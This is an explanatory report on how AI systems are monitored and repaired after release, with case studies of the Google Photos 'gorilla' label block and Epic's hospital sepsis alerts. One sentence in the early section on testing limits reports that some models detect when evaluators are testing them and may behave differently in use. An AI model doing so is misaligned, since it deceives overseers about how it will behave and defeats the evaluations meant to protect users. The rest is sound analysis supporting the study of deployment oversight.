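# How AI systems are tested and repaired after release

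## What testing after release involves

Post-deployment testing means repeatedly measuring an AI system after it has entered real use. It includes monitoring live traffic, which consists of users' requests and the system's answers, and running tests on a schedule, such as nightly or monthly. Developers test the system against responsibility criteria, which are stated requirements for its conduct or effects, such as safety, fairness, honesty, privacy or reliability.

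When a system fails a criterion, its developers can limit the harm, repair the cause, or do both. A quick mitigation limits harm within hours or days without removing the cause. Developers might add a blocklist (words, topics or labels the system may not use), filter inputs or outputs, restrict who may use a feature, or roll back to an earlier version. With a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, they can also edit the system prompt, which gives the model the operator's standing instructions before the user's message. A structural change addresses the cause through new training data, a changed training signal, a redesigned component or a changed release process. It usually takes longer, and a team that has already stopped the visible harm may never make the change.

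### Why tests before release fall short

Developers often test at length before release, but no test team can list everything that millions of people will type, photograph or say. Google's *Responsible AI practices*, a page of advice for developers, uses speech recognition as an example. A system trained on the voices of American adults works well for most of them. Then teenagers use new slang, British users speak with regional accents, and the system turns out to work poorly even for American adults who stutter. The team could have predicted the accents, but it may well learn about the problem with stuttering only after people start using the system.

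The same input can also produce different outputs. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts this variation among the main limits of testing before release. It matters because tests can easily miss rare failures. The prevalence of a failure is the share of outputs, conversations or users in which it occurs. If the prevalence of dangerous answers from a chatbot is one in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations will miss the problem about nine times out of ten. Testers would need about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming those conversations resemble real ones. In a service that handles a million conversations a day, the failure would occur about a hundred times daily.

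Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, that can lower its performance. A fraud detector's inputs drift when customers start shopping by phone. The relation drifts when thieves change their methods and a kind of purchase that used to be innocent becomes a sign of fraud. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found plenty of tools for detecting changed inputs. Only two of the sources monitored changes in the relation, which engineers call concept drift and which are harder to detect because someone has to know the correct outputs.

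A system can also distort the evidence used to evaluate it. In a feedback loop, its outputs affect the data that developers later use to judge or train it. A bank that refuses everyone its credit model rejects never learns which of them would have repaid, so the model's mistakes about those people stay hidden and may pass into the next model's training data. Some models have also detected when evaluators were testing them, as Rao and colleagues note, so they may behave differently in use.

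### From DevOps to MLOps

Software engineers had long monitored their programs in operation. By 2008, according to Rao and colleagues, the field was converging on DevOps, which combines software development with operations and automates tests throughout. Engineers later extended DevOps to machine learning as MLOps, and firms have since proposed LLMOps for language models and AgentOps for agents, which carry out tasks in many steps.

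Machine-learning systems can fail without obvious signs. An ordinary program that breaks tends to crash, slow down or return an error, and an engineer can trace the fault in the code. A learned model may keep answering promptly while its answers get worse. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) point out in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* that processor and memory use can look normal throughout. MLOps therefore adds checks on the data and the predictions, and records which data and settings produced each model.

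Technical monitoring may not be enough. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026), based on work with Swedish companies and public agencies including Volvo Group and the national tax agency, argues that most MLOps frameworks end once a model is running and technically monitored. Whether the model does any good depends on the application around it and on what people do with its output. Server statistics won't show, for example, that case workers keep overriding a model's recommendations.

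### Google's advice on fixing a live system

Google warns developers that "issues will occur" after release because any model of the world is imperfect "almost by definition", and advises them to leave time in their product plans to deal with these issues. It also recommends balancing simple fixes, such as blocklists, with "longer-term learned solutions", and analysing how the deployed model differs from the candidate model proposed to replace it before making an update.

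A blocklist stops exactly what its author put on it. It misses variant spellings and new insults, and it also blocks harmless uses of listed words. A learned solution changes what the model does, so it may carry over to cases that nobody listed. It may also carry over badly, which is one reason to compare the updated model with the previous version. Updates can cause regressions, which are failures in something that worked before, and averages easily hide them. If an update fixes five answers in every hundred and breaks three others, overall accuracy rises by two points, but the people who relied on those three are worse off. Google therefore recommends measuring error rates separately for different groups of users and running a set of difficult cases at every update.

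The guidance has been public since at least January 2019, when readers of a statistics blog at Columbia University discussed it under the heading *Google on Responsible AI Practices*. One reader wondered whether Google had ever dropped a feature because of the policy, or whether it was "only lip service". Google has since changed the text. Its blog post *Responsible AI* describes quarterly updates, and the current version discusses generative AI. Google advises balancing short-term and long-term fixes but gives no rule for doing so. It doesn't specify how long a blocklist may substitute for a repair, or who should decide.

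### The testing cycle

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyze and respond. Adding Google's distinction between quick and lasting fixes, and its comparison of versions, gives a cycle of nine steps: criterion, measure, signal, triage, quick mitigation, search for the cause, structural change, comparison and staged release. Jönsson and colleagues describe the jobs in organisations that run AI systems. These jobs match the steps fairly well, though in a small company one person may do most of the jobs.

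The cycle starts with a criterion that testers can measure, such as "No more than one conversation in 10,000 may recommend a dangerous dose of a medicine," rather than "The assistant should be safe." Product managers and business analysts write these criteria with lawyers and with domain experts, who know what a dangerous dose is. Jönsson and colleagues recommend involving the lawyers from the beginning, because waiting until deployment for legal review forces expensive rework. In some of the systems that Nirujan and colleagues reviewed, engineers turn the criterion into code, so that the release software blocks any update that misses a safety threshold.

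Next, data scientists choose a measure. The best measure compares outputs with the truth, but the truth may not be known for months, if ever. They often use a grader instead, which is a model or person that labels outputs as meeting or failing a criterion. Graders make mistakes, and when failures are rare, false alarms can outnumber real failures. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad, and a grader catches every bad answer but also wrongly flags one good answer in 100. Among 1,000 answers it flags about eleven, only one of which is bad. A team that counted every flag as a failure would overstate the failure rate about elevenfold. People therefore need to recheck a sample, and Naveed and colleagues recommend including answers that the grader passed, because any failures it missed will be among them.

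A signal is any evidence that the system may be failing a criterion, such as a measure that crosses its threshold, a run of complaints, or a reporter's phone call. The choice of statistic affects how early the signal comes. Nirujan and colleagues describe a tool called Augur, whose developers deliberately introduced drift and compared several ways of measuring the gap between old and new data. KL divergence could give an early indication of change, while energy distance built up steadier evidence of a lasting decline. Engineers stop reading alarms when too many are false, so the choice between measures depends on whether a late alarm or a false one would do more harm.

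Someone, usually an on-call engineer, must then triage the failure. They read actual examples to work out whether it is real, how serious it is, how many people it affects and whether it is still happening. A drift alarm in December, for example, may be caused by a broken data feed or by ordinary changes in how people behave around Christmas.

If the harm is serious, engineers apply a quick mitigation before anyone understands the cause. A rollback works well when a recent update caused the failure, but it doesn't fix older failures, and it also removes the update's improvements. A filter keeps those improvements but hides bad outputs, so the team can no longer tell from live answers whether the underlying model is getting better or worse. Naveed and colleagues list evidence lost to corrective action among the obstacles to monitoring. A careful team therefore logs what the filter blocks.

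Data scientists and machine-learning engineers look for the cause of a bad answer, which may lie in the data, the model, the computers that run it or the application that displays it. A fault in one place often shows up in another. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 31 of the 94 sources reported difficulty locating causes, making it the most commonly reported problem. If a team doesn't realize that a broken data feed caused the errors, retraining the model on recent data would train it on the broken data.

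The structural change and who makes it depend on the cause. Data engineers repair data, data scientists retrain models, and application engineers rebuild the parts that users see. The team then compares the candidate with the deployed model on the same inputs. A sensible test set contains the failures that prompted the investigation, older hard cases, and a broad sample of ordinary requests to catch regressions. Google advises updating such sets regularly so that they reflect current use and the model is less likely to have been trained on them.

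### Staged release

A candidate that passes the comparison has been tested only on inputs the team chose. A staged release gradually exposes it to real use, and the team can stop the release at any point.

In shadow running, the deployed model continues to serve all users while the candidate model receives copies of their requests. Only the team sees the candidate's answers, so the test puts nobody at risk, though it uses extra computing power. The method is limited for chatbots because users can't react to the candidate's answers. A person's second message depends on the first reply, and some failures appear only after a long exchange.

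Engineers next release the new version to a small share of users, perhaps 1%, which they call a canary release. If complaints or error rates rise, they return those users to the old version. Keeping the group small limits the harm, but it also limits the evidence engineers can collect. On a service with a million conversations a day, 1% is 10,000 conversations, so a failure that occurs once in 10,000 will appear about once a day, and a two-day trial could miss it.

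An A/B test compares two versions by giving the new one to randomly chosen users while the others keep the old one. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, so a large enough difference between them probably comes from the update. In a canary release without random choice, the difference may come from the users instead. If the first users are all volunteers, for example, they may be unusually forgiving. Even a good A/B test shows only how the versions differ on what the team chose to measure. Users may prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, and a test that counts approving clicks would then favour the worse version. According to Jönsson and colleagues, the decision to go ahead is made either by a manager advised by a data scientist or automatically, using thresholds.

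### Current practice

The NIST publication, known as NIST AI 800-4 and dated March 2026, is an attempt to find out how far practice matches any such scheme. Rao and colleagues work at the institute's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for invited outsiders and a larger one for a consortium of companies and researchers. They thank about 200 outside experts. They also gathered 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. From this they drew six categories of monitoring:

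- functionality: whether the system still works as intended
- operations: whether the service stays up and responds consistently
- human factors: whether people get transparent, high-quality output from it
- security: where it is open to attack and misuse
- compliance: whether it meets laws and rules, some of which now require monitoring after release
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects help people to flourish

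Several of these include responsibility criteria. Human factors came up more in the workshops than in the papers, which gave more space to security. Rao and colleagues suggest, based on this difference, that researchers may be neglecting human factors.

The participants complained of missing standards. Teams lack agreed metrics, and each public database of AI incidents applies its own criteria, so failure rates are hard to compare across companies. Competitive pressure also discourages careful monitoring. Participants described developers who move fast even where mistakes are dangerous, customers with little reason to pay extra for monitoring, and companies with little to gain by reporting incidents. Privacy is a harder problem because it conflicts with other responsibility criteria. To find harmful conversations, a person or program must read conversations, and people tell chatbots private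 things. Removing names doesn't fully solve this, since the times and details of a person's activity can still identify them.

Participants also found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" These quotations come from notes, and the workshops drew people interested in the subject, so we can't tell from them how common each problem is. They are consistent with the literature, however. Naveed and colleagues found that software does most of the detection and alerting, while people still do most of the diagnosis. The responses they found in use were mainly automatic retraining and filters that block bad output, both of which carry out a fixed action whatever the cause. Nirujan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies and likewise found few systems that connect a signal from live use to an accountable person and a record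 of what was done.

There is little evidence that the monitoring itself works. Naveed and colleagues found that 45 of 78 sources presenting a method or tool included no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. Two thirds of the sources on generative AI were websites for tools. Companies may know more than they publish, but a buyer choosing a monitoring product has little evidence beyond the seller's claims.

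### An invented example

An online shoe shop runs a support chatbot that looks up the shop's policy pages before it answers. The shop allows no more than one refund answer in 1,000 to misstate the policy. Each week a grader model checks 2,000 refund conversations, and staff recheck every conversation it flags and 100 that it passes.

In the second week of January, the number of confirmed errors jumps from one to 38, and three angry customers write in. The engineer on call reads all 38 and finds that in 33 of them the chatbot promised a refund on sale items, which the shop now only exchanges. That afternoon the team adds a filter that sends any question about returning a sale item to a human agent. The false promises stop, but the average wait for an agent rises from two minutes to eleven.

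The shop had changed its policy on 1 January, but the old page was still in the collection that the chatbot searches. Rolling back the model would not have helped, because nobody had changed it. The same question now has a different correct answer, which is drift in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. The engineers give every policy page a start and an end date, let the chatbot search only the pages in force, and test the chatbot as part of every policy change.

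The engineers compare this candidate with the deployed version on 500 questions, including the 33 failures. The candidate gets all 33 right, but it gets a dozen others wrong that the deployed version answered correctly. All twelve are from customers who bought in December and are still covered by the old policy. The engineers make the chatbot check the order date first, repeat the comparison, and find no regressions.

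The new version runs in shadow for two days and then goes to a random 5% of customers for a week, which covers about 2,000 refund conversations. The team switches the filter off for those customers because the filter would stop the chatbot from answering the questions it used to get wrong. Staff find one error in the 2,000 conversations. The shop then releases the new version to everyone, removes the filter, and adds the 33 questions and the dozen from December to its regular tests.

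## Google Photos and the blocked "gorilla" label

Google Photos stores people's pictures and lets them search by what the pictures show. When the app was released in May 2015, it used an image classifier, a model that assigns labels such as "dog" or "beach" to pictures. At the end of June, Jacky Alciné, a Black software engineer in New York, found that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend "gorillas". He complained on Twitter and asked what sample images the company had used. As far as published accounts show, Google learned of the failure from his complaint.

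According to PetaPixel's *Google's Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023), Google said it was "appalled and genuinely sorry" and announced that, as a quick mitigation, the app would stop applying the label to groups of photos. The company also promised longer-term work on words that need care in photos of people and on image recognition itself, including better recognition of dark-skinned faces.

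### What journalists found in 2018 and 2023

In January 2018, WIRED tested Google Photos with 40,000 images containing animals, according to a report in the AI Incident Database (2018). WIRED found that Google had blocked the label "gorilla" and had not restored it. A spokesperson confirmed this and said that "chimp", "chimpanzee" and "monkey" were blocked too. The spokesperson explained that image labelling was "nowhere near perfect". DIYPhotography's *There, I fixed it* dates the three extra blocks to after 2015, while other accounts put all four in 2015. Searches for "black man" and "black woman" returned black-and-white pictures of people, sorted by gender but not by race.

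According to a news report on the test, reposted by the blog 411scope (2018), the primate labels that Google had blocked in Google Photos still worked in Google Assistant and the Cloud Vision API, an image-labelling service that Google sells to other companies.

The New York Times repeated the test in May 2023 with 44 images of people, animals and objects. Google Photos found the cats and kangaroos but returned nothing for gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although some of the photos showed primates. Apple's photo app also failed on most primates. Its only results for "gorilla" were pictures containing the word, such as one of a roll of Gorilla Tape.

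Forty-four pictures are enough to reveal a block, because a classifier that recognises kangaroos should also recognise at least one ape. But neither newsroom could see how the classifier would label a Black person's face without the block. Google also changed its explanation. In 2018 it blamed immature technology, which suggests that the block might end when the technology improved. In 2023 it said that the benefit of the labels "does not outweigh the risk of harm", and named no improvement that would change that judgement.

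### The position in 2026

The New York Times test appears to be the latest published test of primate searches. Museum of Failure's undated page *Google PHOTOS* describes the block as still in place after "nearly a decade", but cites no test.

Google has changed the search feature considerably since 2023. It announced Ask Photos, a version in which its Gemini model answers questions about a user's pictures (Selier, 2024, *Ask Photos*), and later combined it with the classic search. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that Ask Photos often struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. If the block is still in place, it could explain this, but so could a generally poor search, and another user complained that Ask Photos can't find pictures by the text in them.

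Google Photos seems to block other words too. Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (August 2026) described a user who got no results for "weed", "cannabis" or "marijuana" in Ask Photos, and who said the classic search failed too. A search for "hemp" brought up the cannabis pictures. This is one user's experience, and it doesn't show whether "gorilla" is still blocked.

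### How a label block works

A typical classifier scores each photo for every label in its set. The app keeps the labels that score above a threshold and stores them with the photo, so a search for "dog" retrieves photos with that label. Developers can block a word with an output block, which discards the label after the classifier produces it, or a query block, which rejects the word when a user searches for it. Published accounts don't describe exactly how Google built its block, but a query block alone would not have helped Alciné, because the app had applied the label without anyone searching for it.

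An output block reliably stops the listed word from appearing, while a query block only stops users from searching for it. Neither changes how the classifier scores an image, so whatever led it to confuse a person with an ape remains. If the app discards the highest-scoring label, it may show the next one, and "chimpanzee" or "animal" would be no less offensive. Developers therefore have to block related words too, which also prevents harmless uses of those words.

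### What the block costs

The most obvious loss is that users can't search for their gorilla photos. A zookeeper with hundreds of them gets an empty page and may conclude that the app has lost them. According to an article in The Conversation, switching off a function is acceptable as a short-term response, but in the long run it makes the internet less useful and welcoming for people of colour and women.

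The block also removes much of the pressure to repair the classifier, because users no longer have offensive labels to screenshot and post, and engineers have more urgent work. The Markup compares the case with Google searches for "Black girls", which in 2012 returned a pornographic site as the first result. After the scholar Safiya Umoja Noble wrote about it, pornographic sites quietly disappeared from those results, but The Markup's later reporting indicated that Google had not fixed the underlying problem.

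Blocking a label in one product does not protect the users of another. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* reports that Google's image-labelling service gave different labels depending on skin tone, and that the company apologized and changed the system. AlgorithmWatch's later *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* found that services from both Apple and Google still produced racist results.

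Finally, the block prevents outsiders from measuring the failure. They can't tell whether the classifier behind it has been repaired, since the "gorilla" label never appears either way. Google could count the suppressed labels internally and check how many were applied to photos of people, but the public accounts of the case contain no such figures.

### The case for a permanent block

Google's 2023 statement can be expanded into a strong argument for blocking the label. Calling a person a gorilla is much worse than calling a cat a dog. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), a study of image collections used to train AI models, describes how racial hierarchies placed Europeans at the top and Africans close to apes, and how the comparison persists in the treatment of Black footballers and in caricatures of Barack Obama. A label from a photo app repeats that insult, perhaps on a picture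 of someone's child. Users lose very little when the label is blocked, because few people photograph gorillas and those who do can find the pictures by date.

Google Photos is so large that better technology doesn't remove the problem. Google warns in its guidance that "even a low error rate can allow for the occasional very bad mistake". The service had 1.5 billion monthly users and more than 9 trillion stored photos and videos by May 2025, according to PetaPixel's *Google Photos Turns 10, Now Hosts Over 9 Trillion Photos and Videos* (2025).

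An invented example shows what this means. Suppose a classifier sorts a billion photos of people and wrongly labels one in a million "gorilla". That is an excellent error rate, and it yields 1,000 such labels. Now suppose that 100 million of the photos show Black people and that the errors fall unevenly:

| Photos showing | Number of photos | Errors per million | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 100 million | 5.5 | 550 |
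| Everyone else | 900 million | 0.5 | 450 |
| All people | 1 billion | 1.0 | 1,000 |

Black people appear in a tenth of the photos but receive more than half of the wrong labels, a disparity that can't be seen in the overall rate. Suppose too that the block causes 55,000 failed searches for real gorillas over the same period. Keeping the block makes sense if one of the 550 insults does more harm than 100 failed searches, and most people would probably agree that it does. Google Photos stored more than 9,000 times as many photos and videos in 2025 as the billion in this example.

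I find no good reply to this argument as far as the label in a family photo app is concerned.

This argument supports hiding the label, but it is not a reason to leave the classifier unrepaired, since a company can hide the label and also repair the classifier. The argument is also weaker where the label is more useful. For example, a conservation project that sorts pictures from forest cameras needs the "gorilla" label, and few of its pictures show people.

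### Repairing the classifier

PetaPixel writes that Google blamed the 2015 error on too few photos of Black people in its training data, though the article gives no source. If so, the natural remedy is more representative data, but developers also have to inspect and filter what they add. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* found pictures of Black people labelled "gorilla" in LAION, a huge collection of captioned images from the web, and concluded that dehumanizing associations got worse as datasets and models grew.

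Testers also need error rates for each subgroup. For this label, a false positive is a person labelled as a gorilla, and a false negative is a gorilla that the classifier misses. OpenAI measured something close to the false positive rate in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced CLIP, a model that matches images with text. OpenAI had CLIP sort 10,000 pictures of faces into categories that included "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan". CLIP put 4.9% of all the faces into one of those four categories. The rate was about 14% for Black faces and under 8% for every other racial group. CLIP had to choose a category for every picture, whereas a photo app can leave a doubtful one unlabelled, so these figures don't estimate the error rate of Google Photos.

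Two years later *DataComp* (2023), a project on choosing training data, repeated the test with models trained on filtered web images. These models classed at most 0.1% of faces in any subgroup as non-human. The error rate can evidently fall a long way, although these models differed from the earlier ones in more than their filtering. They still made other errors, such as misclassifying 20.7% of the Black men in the same set of faces as women. Even a 0.1% error rate would mean 100,000 wrong labels among the 100 million photos of Black people in the invented example.

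Test results also depend on how harmful labels are counted. *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models* (2024) used videos of people who had stated their own age and gender, and counted a prediction as harmful if most of a model's top five labels were harmful. That rule suits a broad comparison of models, but it would not count a prediction as harmful if "gorilla" appeared with four harmless labels. A test for this failure should count every appearance of the label.

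Developers can also set a higher confidence threshold for showing harmful labels. In the invented example, this might cut the 1,000 errors to 20 while still finding 60 of every 100 real gorillas. It works only if the classifier's mistakes tend to have low confidence scores, and it leaves the underlying associations in place. When OpenAI's researchers labelled pictures of members of Congress using a 4% threshold, the labels included words such as "lawmaker". When they used 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men.

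Changing the list of labels can also help. CLIP had placed 35% of children aged three to nine in a criminal or non-human category. When the researchers added the category "child", the share fell to 4.3% without retraining.

### Evidence that would justify lifting the block

A perfect score on a public test set would not be enough. If a classifier makes no errors on 10,000 photos of Black people, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about three in 10,000. In the invented example, that rate would allow up to 30,000 wrong labels. A company willing to accept about one wrong label would need an error rate of one in 100 million. To demonstrate that rate, it would have to test the classifier on roughly 300 million photos without an error.

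Nobody can assemble and check such a set by hand, but shadow running could supply enough photos. The classifier would assign the blocked label internally, and reviewers would look only at the photos that received it, since these would include every false positive. The photos are private, so Google would need users' permission. The volunteers would have to include enough Black people, photographed in poor light and at odd angles as well as in portraits. Reviewers would also have to check photos of real gorillas, because a classifier that never uses the label would make no false positives but would be no more useful than the block.

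Ask Photos would need its own test, since a model that answers questions can make the same mistake in a sentence. *Ask Me Again Differently* (2025) asked models of this type questions such as whether the person in a picture was polite, and compared the probability of a "yes" across ten skin tones. The differences were statistically significant for every model tested. Those models were small, open ones, not Gemini, and a statistically significant difference can be small, but the result is a reason to test Ask Photos separately before removing any block from it.

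## Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Sepsis occurs when the body's extreme response to an infection damages its organs. One in three patients who die in hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Antibiotics and fluids work best when given early, but early sepsis is hard to tell from other illnesses. Many US hospitals therefore run a prediction model that checks patients' electronic records for signs of sepsis and alerts staff. Epic Systems released one of the most widely used models, the Epic Sepsis Model, in 2018. In 2021, 56% of US hospitals and health systems used the company's software.

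A sepsis model's errors are harder to notice than an offensive label in a photo app. When the model misses a case, the patient gets sicker, and a false alert looks like sensible caution. To find out how well the model works, someone has to compare thousands of its predictions with what happened to the patients.

### From score to alert

Every 15 minutes, the model uses a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other records to calculate a score from 0 to 100. In the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, Karandeep Singh, who headed the committee overseeing clinical AI at the university's hospitals, explained the score as the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Michigan Medicine, the university's health system, used 6 for inpatients, and many others used 5 or 6.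 A lower threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms.

When a score crosses the threshold, the patient's medical team gets an alert. A nurse or doctor then examines the patient and decides whether to order antibiotics, a blood culture to look for bacteria, or a test for lactate, which can build up when organs get too little oxygen. An alert is useful only if it arrives before the staff notice the problem and they still take alerts seriously. False alarms also upset staff. MedCity News (2021) reported concern about "moral distress" among nurses, who wondered at each warning whether they were failing the patient.

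### The 2021 validation at Michigan Medicine

In its information sheet, Epic reported an AUC, or area under the curve, of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and colleagues published an external validation, a test of the model by people who did not build it, using patients whose data had not been used to build it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine between December 2018 and October 2019. They used a definition of sepsis close to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and did not count an alert as a success if it came after a clinician had intervened. The model's AUC was 0.63.

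NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, summarised the main counts. At a threshold of 6 they work out as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All stays | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model caught 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value of 12%. Even if staff responded only to the first alert for each patient, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis. Some of the correct alerts added little, since only 183 of the 843 concerned patients who had not received antibiotics in time.

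Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The two sides had used different labels, the records of who had sepsis and when it began. Epic's developers had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis, and it could use their antibiotic prescriptions as evidence. These prescriptions strongly predict that a patient will be recorded as having sepsis, but they are useless as a warning because the doctor already suspects it.

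Another Michigan study used only data collected before patients with sepsis received any treatment or tests. On that data, the model did no better than chance, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024).

Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 for the first version. A nine-hospital study, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Hospitals therefore could not safely assume that another hospital's results applied to their own patients.

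### COVID-19 and the decision to switch off

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts in four health systems around the start of the first wave of COVID-19, using a threshold of 6 and at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the hospitals together had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients (35% fewer) and 1,363 alerts a day (43% more). The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

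Nurses at Michigan Medicine reported getting more sepsis alerts than they could handle. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after the hospital's first COVID-19 patient, its clinical AI committee switched the alerts off.

Switching a system off is the bluntest quick mitigation. It frees nurses' time immediately but also stops the correct alerts. In the 2021 validation, 183 patients had an alert but no timely antibiotics, or about four a week. Nobody knows how many of them an alert would have helped, especially on a ward where nurses had begun to ignore alerts.

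The evidence on whether sepsis alerts improve patient outcomes is mixed. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where emergency departments used sepsis alerts. That figure covers many different systems, and hospitals that introduce alerts may also train staff to look for sepsis, which could account for some of the difference. Siwicki, in *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, describes a study of Epic's warnings at MetroHealth in Cleveland, which found that patients received antibiotics sooner and had better outcomes. But Wong, Cao and colleagues wrote in 2021 that sepsis warning systems had not reliably improved outcomes.

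A hospital can reduce interruptions without turning off all sepsis alerts by raising the alert threshold or silencing repeat alerts for the same patient. But the system misses more cases at a higher threshold, and silencing repeats doesn't make the first alert more accurate.

### Changed patients or a changed disease

Singh co-wrote two papers that explain the surge differently. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) calls the alerts "spurious" and says that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Four months later, Wong, Cao and colleagues pointed out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations. The remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain why a larger share of them had alerts even if the model was working as well as before.

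If the patients were merely sicker, the model's inputs, x, had drifted. Statisticians call this covariate drift, a change in P(x). If fever had become a poorer sign of bacterial sepsis, that was concept drift, a change in P(y|x), the probability of the outcome y given the inputs. An invented hospital whose model raises an alert for every patient with a fever shows why the difference matters:

| Situation | Alerts | Cases of bacterial sepsis among them | Alerts that are right |
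|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary month | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Twice as many feverish patients, same illnesses | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| A new virus adds 100 feverish patients | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| A new virus replaces half the bacterial infections | 100 | 15 | 15% |

Alerts double when the hospital admits more patients with the same illnesses, and also when the virus adds patients who don't have bacterial sepsis. Counting alerts doesn't show which of these has happened. When the virus replaces bacterial infections, the number of alerts stays the same but their accuracy halves, so a monitor that tracks only inputs or alerts would not detect the problem.

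Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy during the surge, so the claim that the alerts were spurious rests on clinical judgement. Some of the alerts may have been correct, because COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found such sepsis in 28% of hospital stays by infected patients at five Massachusetts hospitals. An alert for one of these patients is correct if the hospital wants to find patients whose organs are failing, but not if it wants to find those who need antibiotics for a bacterial infection.

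A drift alarm therefore does not necessarily mean that care has worsened. Alerts may increase because more patients are dangerously ill, and the alerts may be getting those patients help sooner. But even accurate alerts can do harm if they arrive faster than nurses can respond.

### Control charts

Hospitals don't have to wait for complaints to notice a surge. A control chart shows whether a rate has moved further from its usual level than chance would explain. Let p be the usual share of patients who trigger an alert, and n the number of patients on a given day. The limits are:

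p ± 3√(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a day's share typically differs from p when nothing has changed. If patients trigger alerts independently, the share falls within three standard errors of p on about 99.7% of days.

In a hospital with 400 patients, of whom 9% usually trigger an alert, the standard error is √(0.09 × 0.91 / 400), or 0.0143. Three times that is 0.043, so the limits are 4.7% and 13.3%. On an ordinary day, 36 patients would have alerts, and the chart would raise an alarm at 54.

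The average shares that Wong, Cao and colleagues published show how soon such a chart might have reacted in 2020. The share was 10.6% one week after the first COVID-19 case, 15.2% after two weeks, 20.5% after three and 22.8% after four. If a hospital had followed that average exactly, its first alarm would have depended on its size:

| Patients | Lower limit | Upper limit | First alarm after the first COVID-19 case |
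|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 21.1% | Week 4 |
| 400 | 4.7% | 13.3% | Week 2 |
| 8,593 (all 24 hospitals in week 1) | 8.1% | 9.9% | Week 1 |

In the first week the 24 hospitals produced 911 alerts a day, down from 953 a month earlier. The share of patients with alerts had already risen, but the daily count did not show this because the number of patients was falling. A large hospital that charted this share might have had a week or more to prepare before the point at which Michigan Medicine switched off its alerts, while a small one would have learned of the change from its nurses.

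The formula's limits are too narrow in practice because the same patient can trigger alerts on consecutive days, so the daily figures are not independent. In the eight weeks before the pandemic, the share for the 24 hospitals varied about one and a half times as much as the formula predicts. Widening the limits to match would raise the upper limit from 9.9% to about 10.4%, which is still below the first week's 10.6%.

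Repeated checks also make false alarms more likely. With limits at three standard errors, the chance of a false alarm is only about 0.27% on any one day, but the chance of at least one over a year of daily checks is 63%. A team that ran an ordinary statistical test every week, with the usual 5% error rate, would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within the year. Using more charts increases the number of false alarms. Ten charts in each of 24 hospitals, checked daily, would produce about two every three days.

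The simplest correction divides the total chance of a false alarm that the team will accept by the number of checks. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year to 5%, a daily chart needs limits at about 3.8 standard errors. In the 400-patient hospital, this raises the upper limit from 13.3% to about 14.5%, so the chart detects real changes more slowly. The correction matters even more for proposals such as the one in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, which would allow a hospital to retest a model after every new patient.

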